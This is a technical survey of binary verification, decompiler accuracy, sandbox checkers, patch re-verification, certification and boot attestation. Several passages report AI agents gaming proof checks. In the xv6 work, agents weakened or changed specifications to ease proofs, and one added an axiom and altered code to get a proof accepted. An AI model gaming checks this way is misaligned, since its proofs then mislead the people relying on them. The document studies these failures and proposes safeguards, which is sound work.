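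Verbeek and colleagues tested the lifter on Xen, software that runs several operating systems on one machine and that Amazon has used in its cloud. They lifted 45 of 63 programs and 2,115 of 2,151 library functions, about 400,000 instructions in all. Of the 18 rejected programs, 13 used threads, which the lifter doesn't support. In four others, it could not prove that a return address was intact, and the last one exceeded the four-hour limit.

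The 98% success rate for library functions overstates the result, because the lifted code still contained 244 computed jumps and 720 computed calls whose destinations the tool couldn't determine. The tool marks these places, and its full guarantee applies only to output without such marks. Isabelle checked the graphs of only six small programs, because the team had formalised only about 120 instructions. The Xen results therefore rest on a pencil-and-paper proof of the algorithm and an unproved implementation of it.

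The lifter has to assume that functions outside the file don't modify the caller's stack frame, and it lists each assumption. For a deliberately vulnerable training program, it listed the assumption that a call to `memset` writes no more than 32 bytes. The known attack makes that call write 48 bytes. An auditor can therefore use the list to look for exploits.

*Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (2025) addresses what the program computes. Its tool translates the disassembly into a simpler language and produces a theorem that links the translation to the binary. An auditor can prove a property of the translation, for example that a function adds one to its argument, and then use the theorem to show that the property also holds for the machine code.

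### Recovering C from assembly

Priya and colleagues' decompiler, DeCompCert, goes all the way back to C, though only from 64-bit ARM assembly that CompCert generated. Unproved programs propose a C version, and proved checkers accept or reject the result in nine stages. The theorem is

$$P_C \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\mathrm{Asm}} \Downarrow B$$

for every well-defined behaviour $B$. In words, anything the recovered C program can do, the assembly can do too. An auditor usually wants the opposite, which is that everything the assembly does also appears in the C. Without that, the C program could be harmless and the assembly could still misbehave.

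The opposite direction follows only if somebody proves that the recovered C has no undefined behaviour. For example, an ARM processor returns 0 when a program divides by zero, but C leaves that operation undefined. Even if the decompiler correctly recovers `x / y`, a proof about the C covers the assembly only if `y` is never zero.

When Priya and colleagues supplied the original argument and result types of every function, DeCompCert recovered C for all 3,173 test inputs, most of them single source files. Without those types, it succeeded on 59.2% of 3,164 inputs, and on 82.4% with hints from other tools and longer searches. Some accepted results had wrong types; of 15 accepted files from the zlib library, only three had all types right. The theorem still holds for these results, but the interpretation of the assembly it applies to may be wrong. DeCompCert relies on its unverified front end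 to rule out wrong interpretations.

### Checking code from an untrusted supplier

These methods analyse programs that nobody prepared for analysis. Checking becomes much easier if the supplier has to help.

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula proposed that suppliers attach a proof to the binary. The recipient publishes a safety policy. When a binary arrives, a trusted program derives from it a formula whose truth implies that the binary obeys the policy, and a checker tests whether the attached proof establishes the formula. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or the compiler. If someone alters the binary in transit, the proof will normally fail, but if it still passes, the altered binary also obeys the policy.

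Writing the proofs was long the main obstacle, and the early examples were short network traffic filters. AI agents have removed much of it. The proofs about the 123 libraries could serve the same purpose, because anyone can run the proof checker on them. The program that derives the formula can still be large. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the one in a Java compiler had 23,000 lines.

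Software fault isolation confines a program to its own region of memory and proves nothing else about it. Google's Chrome browser used a version called Native Client to run machine code from websites. The code could access data only in its own memory, execute only from a separate code area, and contact the browser only through fixed entry points. It could not use certain instructions, such as system calls.

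To enforce such rules, the checker has to handle jumps into the middle of an instruction. McCamant's solution divides the code into 16-byte chunks. No instruction may cross a boundary between chunks, and every jump must go to the start of a chunk. This rules out the seven-byte example wherever it is placed, because either the jump lands in the middle of a chunk or the apparent call crosses a boundary.

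Early versions of Google's checker had bugs that attackers could exploit. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues built an alternative, *RockSalt*, and proved it correct in Coq (now Rocq), using a model of the 32-bit x86 processor that omits floating-point instructions. The new checker consists of automatically generated tables and a few tens of lines of trusted C, and checks about a million instructions per second.

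On ARM processors the check can be simpler still, because all instructions are four bytes long. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, verified a checker that is just a list of permitted instructions. Register `x21` holds the start $b$ of a 4 GiB memory region, where $b$ is a multiple of $2^{32}$. With some exceptions, programs may access memory only through register `x18`, and the only permitted way to set it gives

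$$x_{18} = b + (v \bmod 2^{32})$$

where $v$ is any value the program likes. The result always lies within the region. A program with a wrong pointer may damage its own data, but can't reach anyone else's.

The real list has many more instructions, and earlier versions had bugs because some instructions changed registers in unexpected ways. Sotoudeh and Yedidia therefore checked all $2^{32}$ possible instructions. For each one that the checker accepts, a solver proved that it makes no successful access outside the region and leaves the registers in a safe state for the next instruction. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two versions, and found no bugs in the checker. The proof doesn't cover the code that loads the program and handles its requests.

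WebAssembly, a portable program format with a built-in sandbox, needs a similar check after compilation. Chen and colleagues note that the WebAssembly compiler Cranelift has produced machine code that could escape the sandbox. VeriWASM checks the compiled binary for such escapes, but checking for anything else would require rewriting part of its analysis.

Chen and colleagues designed AGORA to handle different policies without trusting a large analyser. An outside tool studies the binary and supplies assertions, such as an upper limit on a register at some point. A small validator checks each assertion against the meaning of the instructions, and another component adds the conditions the policy requires. The policy for fault isolation took about 600 lines of code, and the policy for a defence against one side-channel attack took about 80.

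AGORA doesn't require trust in the solvers that decide the remaining formulas either. It publishes the formulas and pays people who find a counterexample. This seems weaker than a proof, because a lack of reported counterexamples may only mean that nobody capable looked hard enough.

| Check | Properties | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Anything the policy's logic can express and the supplier can prove | Formula generator, proof checker |
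| RockSalt and the ARM checker | Code stays within its memory and its permitted exits | Processor model, the software that runs the sandbox |
| VeriWASM | The same kind of isolation for compiled WebAssembly | The analyser |
| AGORA | Policies expressible as conditions on instructions | Validator, policy code, secure hardware, capable bounty hunters |
| Linux's eBPF verifier | Memory safety, termination, valid calls into the kernel, some protection against leaks | The whole verifier |

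A lock's maker could use fault isolation to stop a plug-in from reading the secret. The maker would need proof-carrying code to show a buyer that the lock opens only for the right code.

### Bugs in Linux's verifier

eBPF lets users load small programs into the running Linux kernel, and a verifier examines each program first. According to Sisto (2025), it has no formal proof of soundness, meaning that nobody has proved that every program it accepts is safe.

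Sandbox checkers require code to have a form that is easy to check. The eBPF verifier allows much more freedom, so it has to track the values each register might hold along each path, and it has grown to more than 22,000 lines. *Analysis of the eBPF Vulnerabilities in the Linux Kernel* (Rizza, Sisto and Valenza, 2026) studies 249 published vulnerability records related to eBPF from 2014 to April 2025 and describes flaws in the verifier as frequent.

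vuln.today's *Ebpf* lists another from September 2026. The verifier handled a test of whether the lower 32 bits of a register are non-zero as if it were a test of all 64. If the register contains $2^{32}$, the full number is non-zero but its lower half is zero. The verifier concluded that the program would always jump, and followed only that path. The real program could continue on the other path, with values the verifier had never considered. An attacker with permission to load eBPF programs could use this to take over the kernel.

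Bugs in the eBPF verifier can also make it reject safe programs, as *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and Bourgeat, 2025) points out. Users notice a rejection immediately. A wrong acceptance is typically silent, according to *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference), so random testing, which is good at finding crashes, tends to miss it.

### How often decompilers are wrong

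Most decompilers come with no proof. Classical ones, such as the free Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays, use fixed rules and leave visible placeholders where they can't determine a type or name. Hex-Rays sometimes produces no output, and *Decaf* (2026) reports that Hex-Rays failed on more than 15% of the functions in some test sets. Newer decompilers use language models, either to rewrite the output of a classical tool or to translate assembly directly.

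*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compared both kinds on 291 functions from open-source libraries. It used a fuzzer to generate inputs by exploring each original function, then ran the decompiled version on the same inputs and compared its results and changes to memory with the original's.

| Decompiler | Output compiles | Matches on every input | Differs on at least one |
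|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly alone | 41% | 28% | 13% |

After LLM4Decompile processed Ghidra's output, more of it compiled but less of it was correct. Liu and colleagues trace many of the errors to details the model invented, such as a field or type found in neither the source nor Ghidra's output. Of the functions with invented details, 53% differed from the original, compared with 20% of the others. A reader can see a placeholder and investigate it, but can't tell an invented field from a real one by looking at it.

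Tests often miss these errors. One function in the study divides an image into columns six units wide, with a narrower one at the end. SK2Decompile, a model-based decompiler, used one variable for both widths. Its version passed all ten tests supplied with the function, because none of them reached the last column, but it was wrong on 30 of 100 generated inputs. On three older collections of functions with tests, 4.9% of the outputs that passed every supplied test still differed from the original. The true rate could be higher, since the fuzzer didn't try every input.

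In DecompileBench, a 2025 study of 23,400 functions, language-model decompilers produced more understandable code than commercial tools but scored 52.2% lower on functional correctness, according to *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026).

For a security audit, the most worrying decompilation error is one that leaves a vulnerability out of the decompiled code, because an auditor who tested only that code would miss it. Liu and colleagues also decompiled 287 functions with known security flaws. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, and in 25 of these the input that crashed the original function did not crash the recompiled one.

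Attackers can tolerate much higher error rates than auditors. Someone who extracts a possible entry code from the lock's binary can try it on the door, and a wrong guess does them little harm. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden master code has to account for the whole program. More than a quarter of the functions that GLM-5.2 rebuilt from assembly matched the original on every input, even though it is a general-purpose model without special training in decompilation. Makers should therefore expect that people with no expertise in reverse engineering can recover much of what a binary contains.

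### A recompiled program needs its own proof

Decompiling a program and recompiling the result unchanged usually produces a new binary from new source code, so no earlier proof covers it. An earlier proof becomes useful again only if someone shows that the old and new programs are equivalent.

*Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly* (Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran, 2024) attempts this for assembly, which is much closer to the binary than C is. The lifter replaces fixed addresses with labels so that people can insert or remove code and then build a new binary with ordinary tools. Rebuilding moves code and data, and a map $\delta$ records the new address for each old one.

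The proof splits both programs into blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run from start to finish without a jump. It then shows that the blocks connect in the same way in both programs, and that for each pair of matching blocks $b$ and $b'$,

$$\mathrm{Effect}_{\delta}(b) = \mathrm{Effect}(b')$$

where $\mathrm{Effect}_{\delta}(b)$ is what the old block does once $\delta$ has translated its addresses. The method assumes that the program's behaviour doesn't depend on where things are in memory. A program that prints the address of a variable would violate this. It also relies on Ghidra to find the blocks, so code that Ghidra misses in both files goes unchecked.

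In tests, 15 of 16 recompiled programs behaved like the originals. The exception, the remote-login program `ssh`, behaved differently in some cases where it should have printed an error message. Verbeek and colleagues traced this to a data value that the operating system fills in when it loads the original but not the recompiled version. The equivalence proof covers a program's own instructions but not linking or loading.

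A recompiled program can be equivalent to the original and still lose a security property. Where the original uses a table of addresses to choose where to jump, the lifter adds an instruction that saves the table index in a new memory location, and the recompiled program uses the saved value to choose its destination. If that index came from a digit of the lock's secret, a copy of the digit would remain in memory after the routine returned. The lock would still give the same answers, but it would no longer have property 4.

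## Patching a verified program and renewing its certificate

Patching a program, like recompiling decompiled code, produces a new program that the old proof doesn't cover. But a patch usually leaves most of the program unchanged, and the maker usually still has the source and the proof, so much of the earlier work may be reusable. Makers now face this situation more often. According to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, after searching for them with AI models such as Claude Mythos.

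### One added bounds check

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VERIBIN*, use the following small function as an example. The patch adds the second half of the condition:

```c
int data[1024];

int foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a >= 1024 || a < 0)      /* the patch adds "|| a < 0" */
        return -1;
    data[a] = bar(b);
    return 0;
}
```

Without the patch, `foo(-1, b)` writes to the four bytes just before the array. The old version is therefore not memory-safe for every value of `a`, and any proof of its memory safety must have assumed that callers never pass a negative number. Suppose a new caller might pass one, so the maker adds the check.

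The source-level proof of `foo` needs only small changes. It gains a case for negative `a`, in which the function returns −1 without accessing the array. In the case where the function writes to the array, the condition now guarantees $0 \le a < 1024$, whereas the proof previously had to assume $0 \le a$.

The binary changes much more. On x86-64, the new check compiles to a comparison and a jump totalling six bytes, so the rest of the function moves. The instruction that writes to the array moves from address `117D` to `1183`. The call to `bar` used to jump back 63 bytes and now jumps back 69. The array stays where it was, so its distance from the instruction that refers to it shrinks from 11,971 bytes to 11,965. The compiler also reversed the first jump, which used to go to the array write if `a` was small enough and now goes to the error return if `a` is too large. Functions after `foo`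 may move as well. If an optimising compiler had copied `foo` into its callers, their instructions would also change.

A proof about the binary refers to these instructions and addresses, so it can break in many places where nothing of interest has happened.

| Proof | What to redo after adding the check | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | The proof of `foo`, and those of its callers if they relied on something that changed | All other source proofs |
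| Source, with a verified compiler | The same, plus a rebuild with the compiler version and options that the theorem covers | The compiler's theorem, which holds for the new source too |
| Source, with translation validation | The same, plus validation of the new binary, which may fail on functions that passed before | All other source proofs |
| Binary | The proof of `foo`, the facts about every instruction that changed or moved, and the final theorem, which must name the new file | Specifications and most of the reasoning |

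### How specifications limit the damage

In a modular proof, the proof of a function $f$ uses only the specifications of the functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$ that it calls, not their code:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(g_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{Spec}(g_k) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Spec}(f)$$

If the patched $f$ still satisfies $\mathrm{Spec}(f)$, its callers' proofs remain valid, because they never used anything else about $f$.

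The xv6 proof follows this pattern. Kaashoek and Zeldovich keep four files for each kernel function, one each for its specification, facts about its instructions, its proof, and a link to the proofs of the functions it calls. A patch that keeps the specification affects the instruction facts and the proof. Early in the project, each function had a single file, and the AI agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier, or weakened it until it was no longer useful.

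The added check in `foo` does change the specification, but harmlessly. Let $P$ be what a function requires of its callers and $Q$ what it promises them. The callers' proofs survive if

$$P_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{old}} \wedge Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{old}}$$

The new version must accept every call that the old one accepted and guarantee at least as much about it. The patched `foo` accepts more calls and treats the old ones the same. If the patch also changed the error code for large values from −1 to −2, the second condition would fail, and the maker would have to check every caller.

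If a program meets its specification and still needs fixing, either the specification or an assumption was wrong, so some patches need a new specification. In Philipp's SSH program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys and every proof still passed. The proofs would also pass after the fix, so passing them doesn't show that the fix is right. The maker has to add the order of the fields to the specification, or the next agent could swap them again.

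A patch can also be too strict. Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues (2025), in *cozy*, describe a database program that joins a command, a user's role and some data with semicolons, then splits the text back into fields. Guests may store data but not delete it. A guest who enters `DELETE;root` as the command can delete data anyway, because the split puts `root` in the role field. A first patch rejects any text with more than two semicolons. This stops the attack but also rejects legitimate data that contains a semicolon. A proof that guests can never delete data would hold for this patch. Only a specification that also requires valid requests to succeed would expose the mistake. The better patch checks only the command for semicolons.

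### What maintenance has cost

seL4 has the longest maintenance record of any large verified program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that when the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, adding one feature, reply capabilities (permissions to answer a message), took about a person-year of re-verification. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, quotes a 2013 review that called the verification of seL4 "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

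Changing what a proof covers can be harder than changing the code. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) discusses extending the seL4 proofs, by then well over a million lines, to cover timing leaks. The new proofs have to record which memory addresses each operation touches, so many operations that only read the kernel's state would also change it in the specification. The researchers first built a separate model to disturb the existing proofs as little as possible.

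Maintaining proofs has become a large part of the seL4 team's work. *Adapting to demand*, by the team's proof engineers, describes a shift from writing new proofs about a fairly stable system to adapting old ones to "rapid and sometimes radical changes". The developers often try out new features first and verify only those that turn out to be worthwhile. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) acknowledge that proofs can help with changes, but updating them takes additional work.

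Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6's source, an agent repaired all the binary proofs within hours, even though any source change can alter the whole kernel file and so should make binary proofs harder to maintain. Few human proof engineers would want to do that after every recompilation. To make later repairs easier, Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had the agents replace fixed addresses with names and write scripts that regenerate the instruction facts and update relative distances. A six-byte shift like the one in `foo` should then need little or no new reasoning.

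Changing a specification remained slow. It often meant editing many files, and problems appeared one at a time, with each round taking about an hour.

The proof also gave Kaashoek and Zeldovich confidence in a patch. When xv6 deleted a file, it marked the file's disk record as free slightly too early. Another process could reuse the record in the meantime, and the kernel could then lose track of it until the next reboot. The fix identified records by number, unlike the rest of the file system code, and they weren't sure it was safe. They added the fix to the official version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with it. Tests would have been much less convincing, because the bug appeared only when two processes interleaved in a particular way.

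### How well AI agents repair proofs

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) defines proof repair as updating proofs automatically when programs or specifications change. Many breakages are trivial. Rocq, for example, automatically names facts that the author hasn't named. *QED at Large* explains that a small change to a theorem can change these names and break any proof that uses them. Some early tools fixed particular problems of this kind, while others handled deeper changes but could leave people with new facts to prove.

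AI agents are more flexible. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested agents on concurrent programs, which run several threads at once, written with Verus, a tool that adds specifications and proofs to Rust. They deleted parts of the proofs in code from four open-source projects and gave the agents 20 minutes to fill each gap. A separate checker made sure that the agents hadn't altered the program or its specification, or assumed what they were supposed to prove.

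Four agent programs, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, each completed between 56 and 64 of 75 focused tasks (75–85%), most of which had a gap in a single function. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents completed only 5 to 8 of 17 modules (29–47%). In a second attempt, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved five of the seven focused tasks that no agent had completed, but only one of the seven remaining modules.

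Agents can probably do more than these numbers show for a maker with more time, since the repairs to xv6 could take several hours and stronger models exist. But the code in VerusWeave never changed, whereas someone repairing a proof after a patch may also have to work out why the old argument no longer holds and whether the patch itself is wrong.

Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, tested whether the old proof helped GPT-6 Astra with 12 updates to small Python functions. The model tried each update twice with the old proof and twice without it, and had three responses per attempt.

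| | With the old proof | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Proved within three responses | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Proved at the first response | 12 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The entire difference in the first row came from one component. Its old proof happened to show how VeriPy represents regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. When Lwin gave both groups this information and repeated the two affected updates, all eight attempts succeeded on the first response. So the old proof may have helped mainly as documentation. But the original functions had only 5 to 17 lines, so this result is weak evidence about a program with a million lines of proof, which nobody would want to redo from scratch.

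Agents sometimes get a proof accepted illegitimately. While working on xv6, one agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't recognised. Lwin found that a proof file for VeriPy could introduce a false assumption, from which anything follows. Lean correctly accepted the resulting theorem, "if this false statement holds, the function is correct", but VeriPy reported that the function was correct without that condition. After a repair, somebody therefore has to compare the theorem's exact statement and its assumptions with the old ones.

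### Proving that nothing else changed

A maker can also prove that the new version behaves like the old one. For updates that should change nothing, VeriPy tries to prove

$$\forall x:\ A_{\text{old}}(x) \Rightarrow \big(A_{\text{new}}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Out}_{\text{old}}(x) = \mathrm{Out}_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

where $A(x)$ means that a version accepts the input $x$, and $\mathrm{Out}$ is the value it returns or the type of error it raises. The condition $A_{\text{new}}(x)$ is there because a new version that accepted no inputs would otherwise pass.

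Lwin's main example is a function in Django, a web framework, that writes a number using the digits 0–9 and the letters a–z. The old version produced the digits from left to right, and the new one produces them from right to left. Lwin proved that each version returns the one correct encoding of every non-negative number, and that both raise the same error for negative ones, so they must agree. A looser specification, such as a limit of 13 characters on the result, wouldn't have been enough, because both versions could satisfy it and still return different strings.

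Of ten pairs of old and new function versions from real projects, VeriPy proved four compatible, but in two of those the function's own code hadn't changed. It found a real difference in one pair, where the old version accepted a name ending in a line break and the new one rejected it. One attempt was inconclusive, and VeriPy didn't yet support the other four pairs.

A security patch is supposed to change something, so the two versions should agree only outside the set $B$ of inputs that the patch is meant to affect:

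$$\forall x \notin B:\ \mathrm{Out}_{\text{new}}(x) = \mathrm{Out}_{\text{old}}(x)$$

For `foo`, $B$ contains the calls with a negative `a`. If the maker has already proved the old version's outputs correct outside $B$, the new version's outputs are correct there too. The maker then has to prove only that the new version's outputs are correct for inputs in $B$.

This works for properties of outputs, but not for timing or leftover secrets. A patch that makes the door lock's `check` stop at the first wrong digit would still pass an equivalence check. To catch such a patch, the maker would have to include the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed in $\mathrm{Out}$, or check the constant-time property separately.

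### Patching a binary without its source

When the source code or the tools to build it no longer exist, several tools can compare the old binary with a patched one. Helbling and colleagues' tool, cozy, runs both versions on symbolic inputs, which stand for many possible values at once, and shows where the results differ. A person then decides whether each difference is intended. *Macaw* (2024) describes PATE, which tries to prove that a property of a binary's observable behaviour holds before and after a patch. If the behaviour differs, PATE summarises the conditions under which it does.

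VeriBin checks whether a patch does nothing except reject more inputs, as many security patches should. It compares the two versions of each changed function and requires four things:

1. The old version accepted every input that the new one accepts. For `foo`, this means that $0 \le a < 1024$ implies $a < 1024$.
2. For accepted inputs, both versions write the same values to memory outside the function's own stack area.
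3. Both return the same value.
4. Both call the same functions with the same arguments.

A solver proves these conditions for matching paths through the two versions. However, VeriBin follows loops only to a small depth. It also uses heuristics, such as a negative return value or an unusually short path, to identify which paths reject an input. It tries to match variables that the compiler has merely moved, and lists these matches as assumptions for a person to check. VeriBin's approval is therefore good evidence that the conditions hold, but it doesn't prove them for the whole function.

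Wu and colleagues collected 125 patches, of which VeriBin could handle 86. It classified 80 of these correctly (93.0%). In all six errors, it wrongly rejected a patch that met all four conditions, and it approved none of the 54 patches that broke one. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 5%. If every patch that ran out of time or memory counts as a failure, the accuracy drops to 66.7%. Many harmless patches also break a condition, for instance by adding a call that writes to a log, so VeriBin can prompt an analyst to review each difference. Wu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 15 minutes per patch.

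VeriBin can expose unannounced changes, though it doesn't check that the patch fixes the flaw. Wu and colleagues used it to detect the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package whose build process an attacker had altered to insert malicious code into the binary. A review of the source patch alone could have missed the backdoor.

SCRIBE (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) creates patches instead of checking them. It decompiles a function to C, lets someone edit it, compiles the result and puts it back into the binary. Decompilers often split a data structure into separate variables, which the compiler may then place in a different order. In one example, other code relies on a 64-byte structure, but only its first four bytes are correct after ordinary recompilation. SCRIBE forces the compiler to keep the original layout. Dai and colleagues used it to patch 13 of 14 known vulnerabilities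 in two collections of Linux tools. In a study with 18 people, every patch attempted with SCRIBE succeeded, compared with 3.7% of those attempted without it. Dai and colleagues judged correctness by running tests.

*Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) transplants fixed code from a newer version of an open-source library into the firmware of ARM devices such as cameras and routers. The tool patched 76% of the targeted flaws in a benchmark and 96% in real firmware. It chooses which code to replace by measuring similarity, and the paper explicitly leaves a formal definition of equivalence out of scope.

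SCRIBE and Match & Mend prove nothing about the patched program, but they leave untouched functions at their old addresses, so a binary proof should need less repair after such a patch than after an ordinary rebuild. If the new function is too large for its old place, SCRIBE stores it elsewhere and puts a jump to it at the old address. The proof would have to cover that jump. VeriBin or PATE could check the patch itself before the proof is repaired.

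### Official certificates

Official certificates depend mainly on tests, reviews and documents, but they also apply to particular versions.

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. A validation lists the module's version and the systems on which a laboratory tested it. A patched module is a new version, so it isn't validated until the government programme accepts it. The programme has shorter procedures for changes that don't affect security, for limited changes that do, and for fixes to published vulnerabilities. Larger changes need a full validation, which in recent years has often taken more than a year, largely because of the queue for government review.

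Makers can reduce the problem by keeping the validated module small. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, puts its validated code in a separate file, so a fix elsewhere in the library doesn't affect the validation.

The FIPS rules are more relaxed than a proof about a binary in that they have allowed makers of software modules to recompile unchanged source for another system and declare that the module still complies. The programme then gives no assurance about that build. The timing leak in Kyber shows the risk, since it appeared when a newer version of Clang compiled unchanged source code.

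A certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, covers one version of a product in a specified configuration. After a change, the maker writes an impact analysis. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version, a process that may take weeks. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results but usually takes months. The European Union's version of the scheme, EUCC, also lets makers have a patching procedure evaluated in advance, including one for critical vulnerabilities.

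Aviation authorities approve software as part of an aircraft or its equipment, usually on the basis of the standard DO-178C. After changing the software, the maker must work out which parts the change affects and verify them again. A new compiler version or different compiler options can invalidate earlier test results even if the source stays the same. A supplement, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests. If the proof is about the source, the maker must also show that the compiled program preserves the proved properties, and some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. Recertification has no standard timetable, and the delay depends on how dangerous a failure would be and whether the authority has to approve the change itself.

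An equivalence proof seems to be ideal evidence for all three kinds of analysis because it shows exactly which behaviour a patch can affect, but it wouldn't remove the wait for government reviewers.

### When the fix can't wait

A company may have to choose between installing an urgent fix and keeping the version of its product that was certified. Suppose it sells a certified firewall whose settings page runs on PHP, a programming language for websites, and PHP's developers release an emergency fix for a critical flaw that attackers already know about. Installing the fix gives customers a version that the evaluators haven't examined, but waiting for the evaluators leaves customers with a valid certificate for a product that attackers know how to break into.

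For a device connected to the internet, the fix should normally come before recertification. A certificate records that a product passed an evaluation at a certain time, and it offers little protection against a flaw that the evaluators didn't know about. The order can be different for a flight-control computer that attackers can't reach, because a hasty patch could be more dangerous than the flaw. Sometimes the operator can keep the certified version for a few days and block access to the vulnerable part, such as a firewall's settings page. Customers whose contracts require certified software should agree with the supplier beforehand on what to do in an emergency.

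### Releasing a patch without losing the guarantee

A maker who wants to keep both the proof and the certificate could proceed as follows:

1. Before any emergency, record the hash of the released file, the exact theorem and its assumptions, the compiler version and options, and the version and configuration that each certificate names.
2. Describe which inputs the patch should affect and what the program should do with them. A person should approve any change to the specification.
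3. Make the smallest patch that works, outside the certified module if possible, and build it with the same tools as before.
4. Let agents repair the proofs, but don't let them edit the specifications. Then compare the theorem and its axioms with the previous ones.
5. Prove that the new version matches the old one for all other inputs. If that is too difficult, compare the two binaries with a tool such as VeriBin and investigate every difference that the patch doesn't explain.
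6. Repeat the checks for timing leaks and leftover secrets on the new binary.
7. Have a second team rebuild the file, run the proof checker and confirm that the theorem refers to the new hash.
8. Send the impact analysis to the laboratory or authority as soon as it is ready. If the patch has to go out before they respond, tell customers which guarantees already cover the new version and which are still pending.

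## Making sure the code that runs is the code that was proved

After a patch, a lock's maker can prove the new binary correct and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But this doesn't show that a particular lock is running that file. Whoever controls the lock can make it run a different file, which may differ only slightly from the proved one.

Suppose the lock's program calls `check` and then acts on the answer. On an x86 processor, this step might compile to:

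| Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| `85 C0` | Test whether the answer in `eax` is 0 |
| `74 0A` | If it is, jump ahead ten bytes to the code that refuses entry |
| (ten bytes) | Open the latch and return |

If someone replaces `74 0A` with `90 90`, two instructions that do nothing, the program never reaches the refusal and the lock opens for every code. Any proof about the original file remains true. If the maker proved only that `check` is correct, that proof also applies to the altered lock, because its copy of `check` is still correct.

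Comparing hashes would reveal the change, but somebody has to compare them on a machine they trust. If the lock's own software does it, an attacker can disable that check in the same way. Defences against tampering differ mainly in who compares the hashes and when.

### Reproducible builds and signatures

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Many builds aren't, because the tools store the time or a folder name in the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Once the maker fixes these details, independent parties can rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the shipped binary. They can then detect code added by an attacker who controls only the maker's build server, or a dishonest maker shipping a binary that doesn't match the published source.

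A proof about source code applies to the shipped file only if the file is shown to come from that source. This link isn't necessary when the proof is about the finished bytes, but a reproducible build still lets buyers check that those bytes were built from the source they have read.

Rebuilding a program doesn't expose a fault that appears in every build. For instance, a second build of XZ Utils from the same release package would also have contained the backdoor.

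To create a digital signature, a software maker signs a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is the one the maker signed, which protects against alteration on a download server or in transit. A signature doesn't show that anybody has proved anything about the file, and a maker can sign the wrong build by mistake. It would help if makers also signed a statement listing the file's hash, the theorem proved about it and the theorem's axioms. Old versions with known flaws keep their valid signatures, so a device should also refuse to install a version older than its current one.

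### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

The code that checks signatures also needs protection. Secure boot starts from code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory, and each stage checks the next before running it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes such a chain in AMD's EPYC server processors. A small security processor first runs its built-in boot ROM, which authenticates a bootloader on a separate flash chip. The bootloader authenticates the modules that initialise the hardware, and the firmware that protects virtual machines comes last.

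Secure boot protects against malware or a thief that can rewrite the storage but not the chip. But nobody can patch a flaw in the boot ROM, and Shen and Qin exploited one in AMD's Milan generation of EPYC processors. They also note that most motherboard makers leave AMD's optional check of the main processor's start-up code unconfigured. On many PCs the owner can switch secure boot off or install other keys, so although it can protect the owner from intruders, it doesn't protect a software maker from the owner.

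Measured boot keeps a record instead of blocking anything. Before starting the next stage, each stage hashes it and adds the result to a protected value $m$, which software cannot set directly:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next stage}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value depends on every stage and on their order. An altered program can't remove its own hash from the record, because the previous stage recorded that hash before the program ran.

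Remote attestation reports the measurement $m$ to someone else, called the verifier. The verifier sends a fresh random number $n$, and the hardware signs $n$ and $m$ with a key that should never leave the chip, then returns the signature. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and $n$ shows that the reply isn't a copy of an earlier one. If $m$ is the value expected for the proved program, the verifier can then, for example, send the lock its secret code.

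Attestation covers only what the machine loaded. If an attacker later takes over the program through a buffer overflow, $m$ stays the same. A proof of memory safety rules out that kind of takeover.

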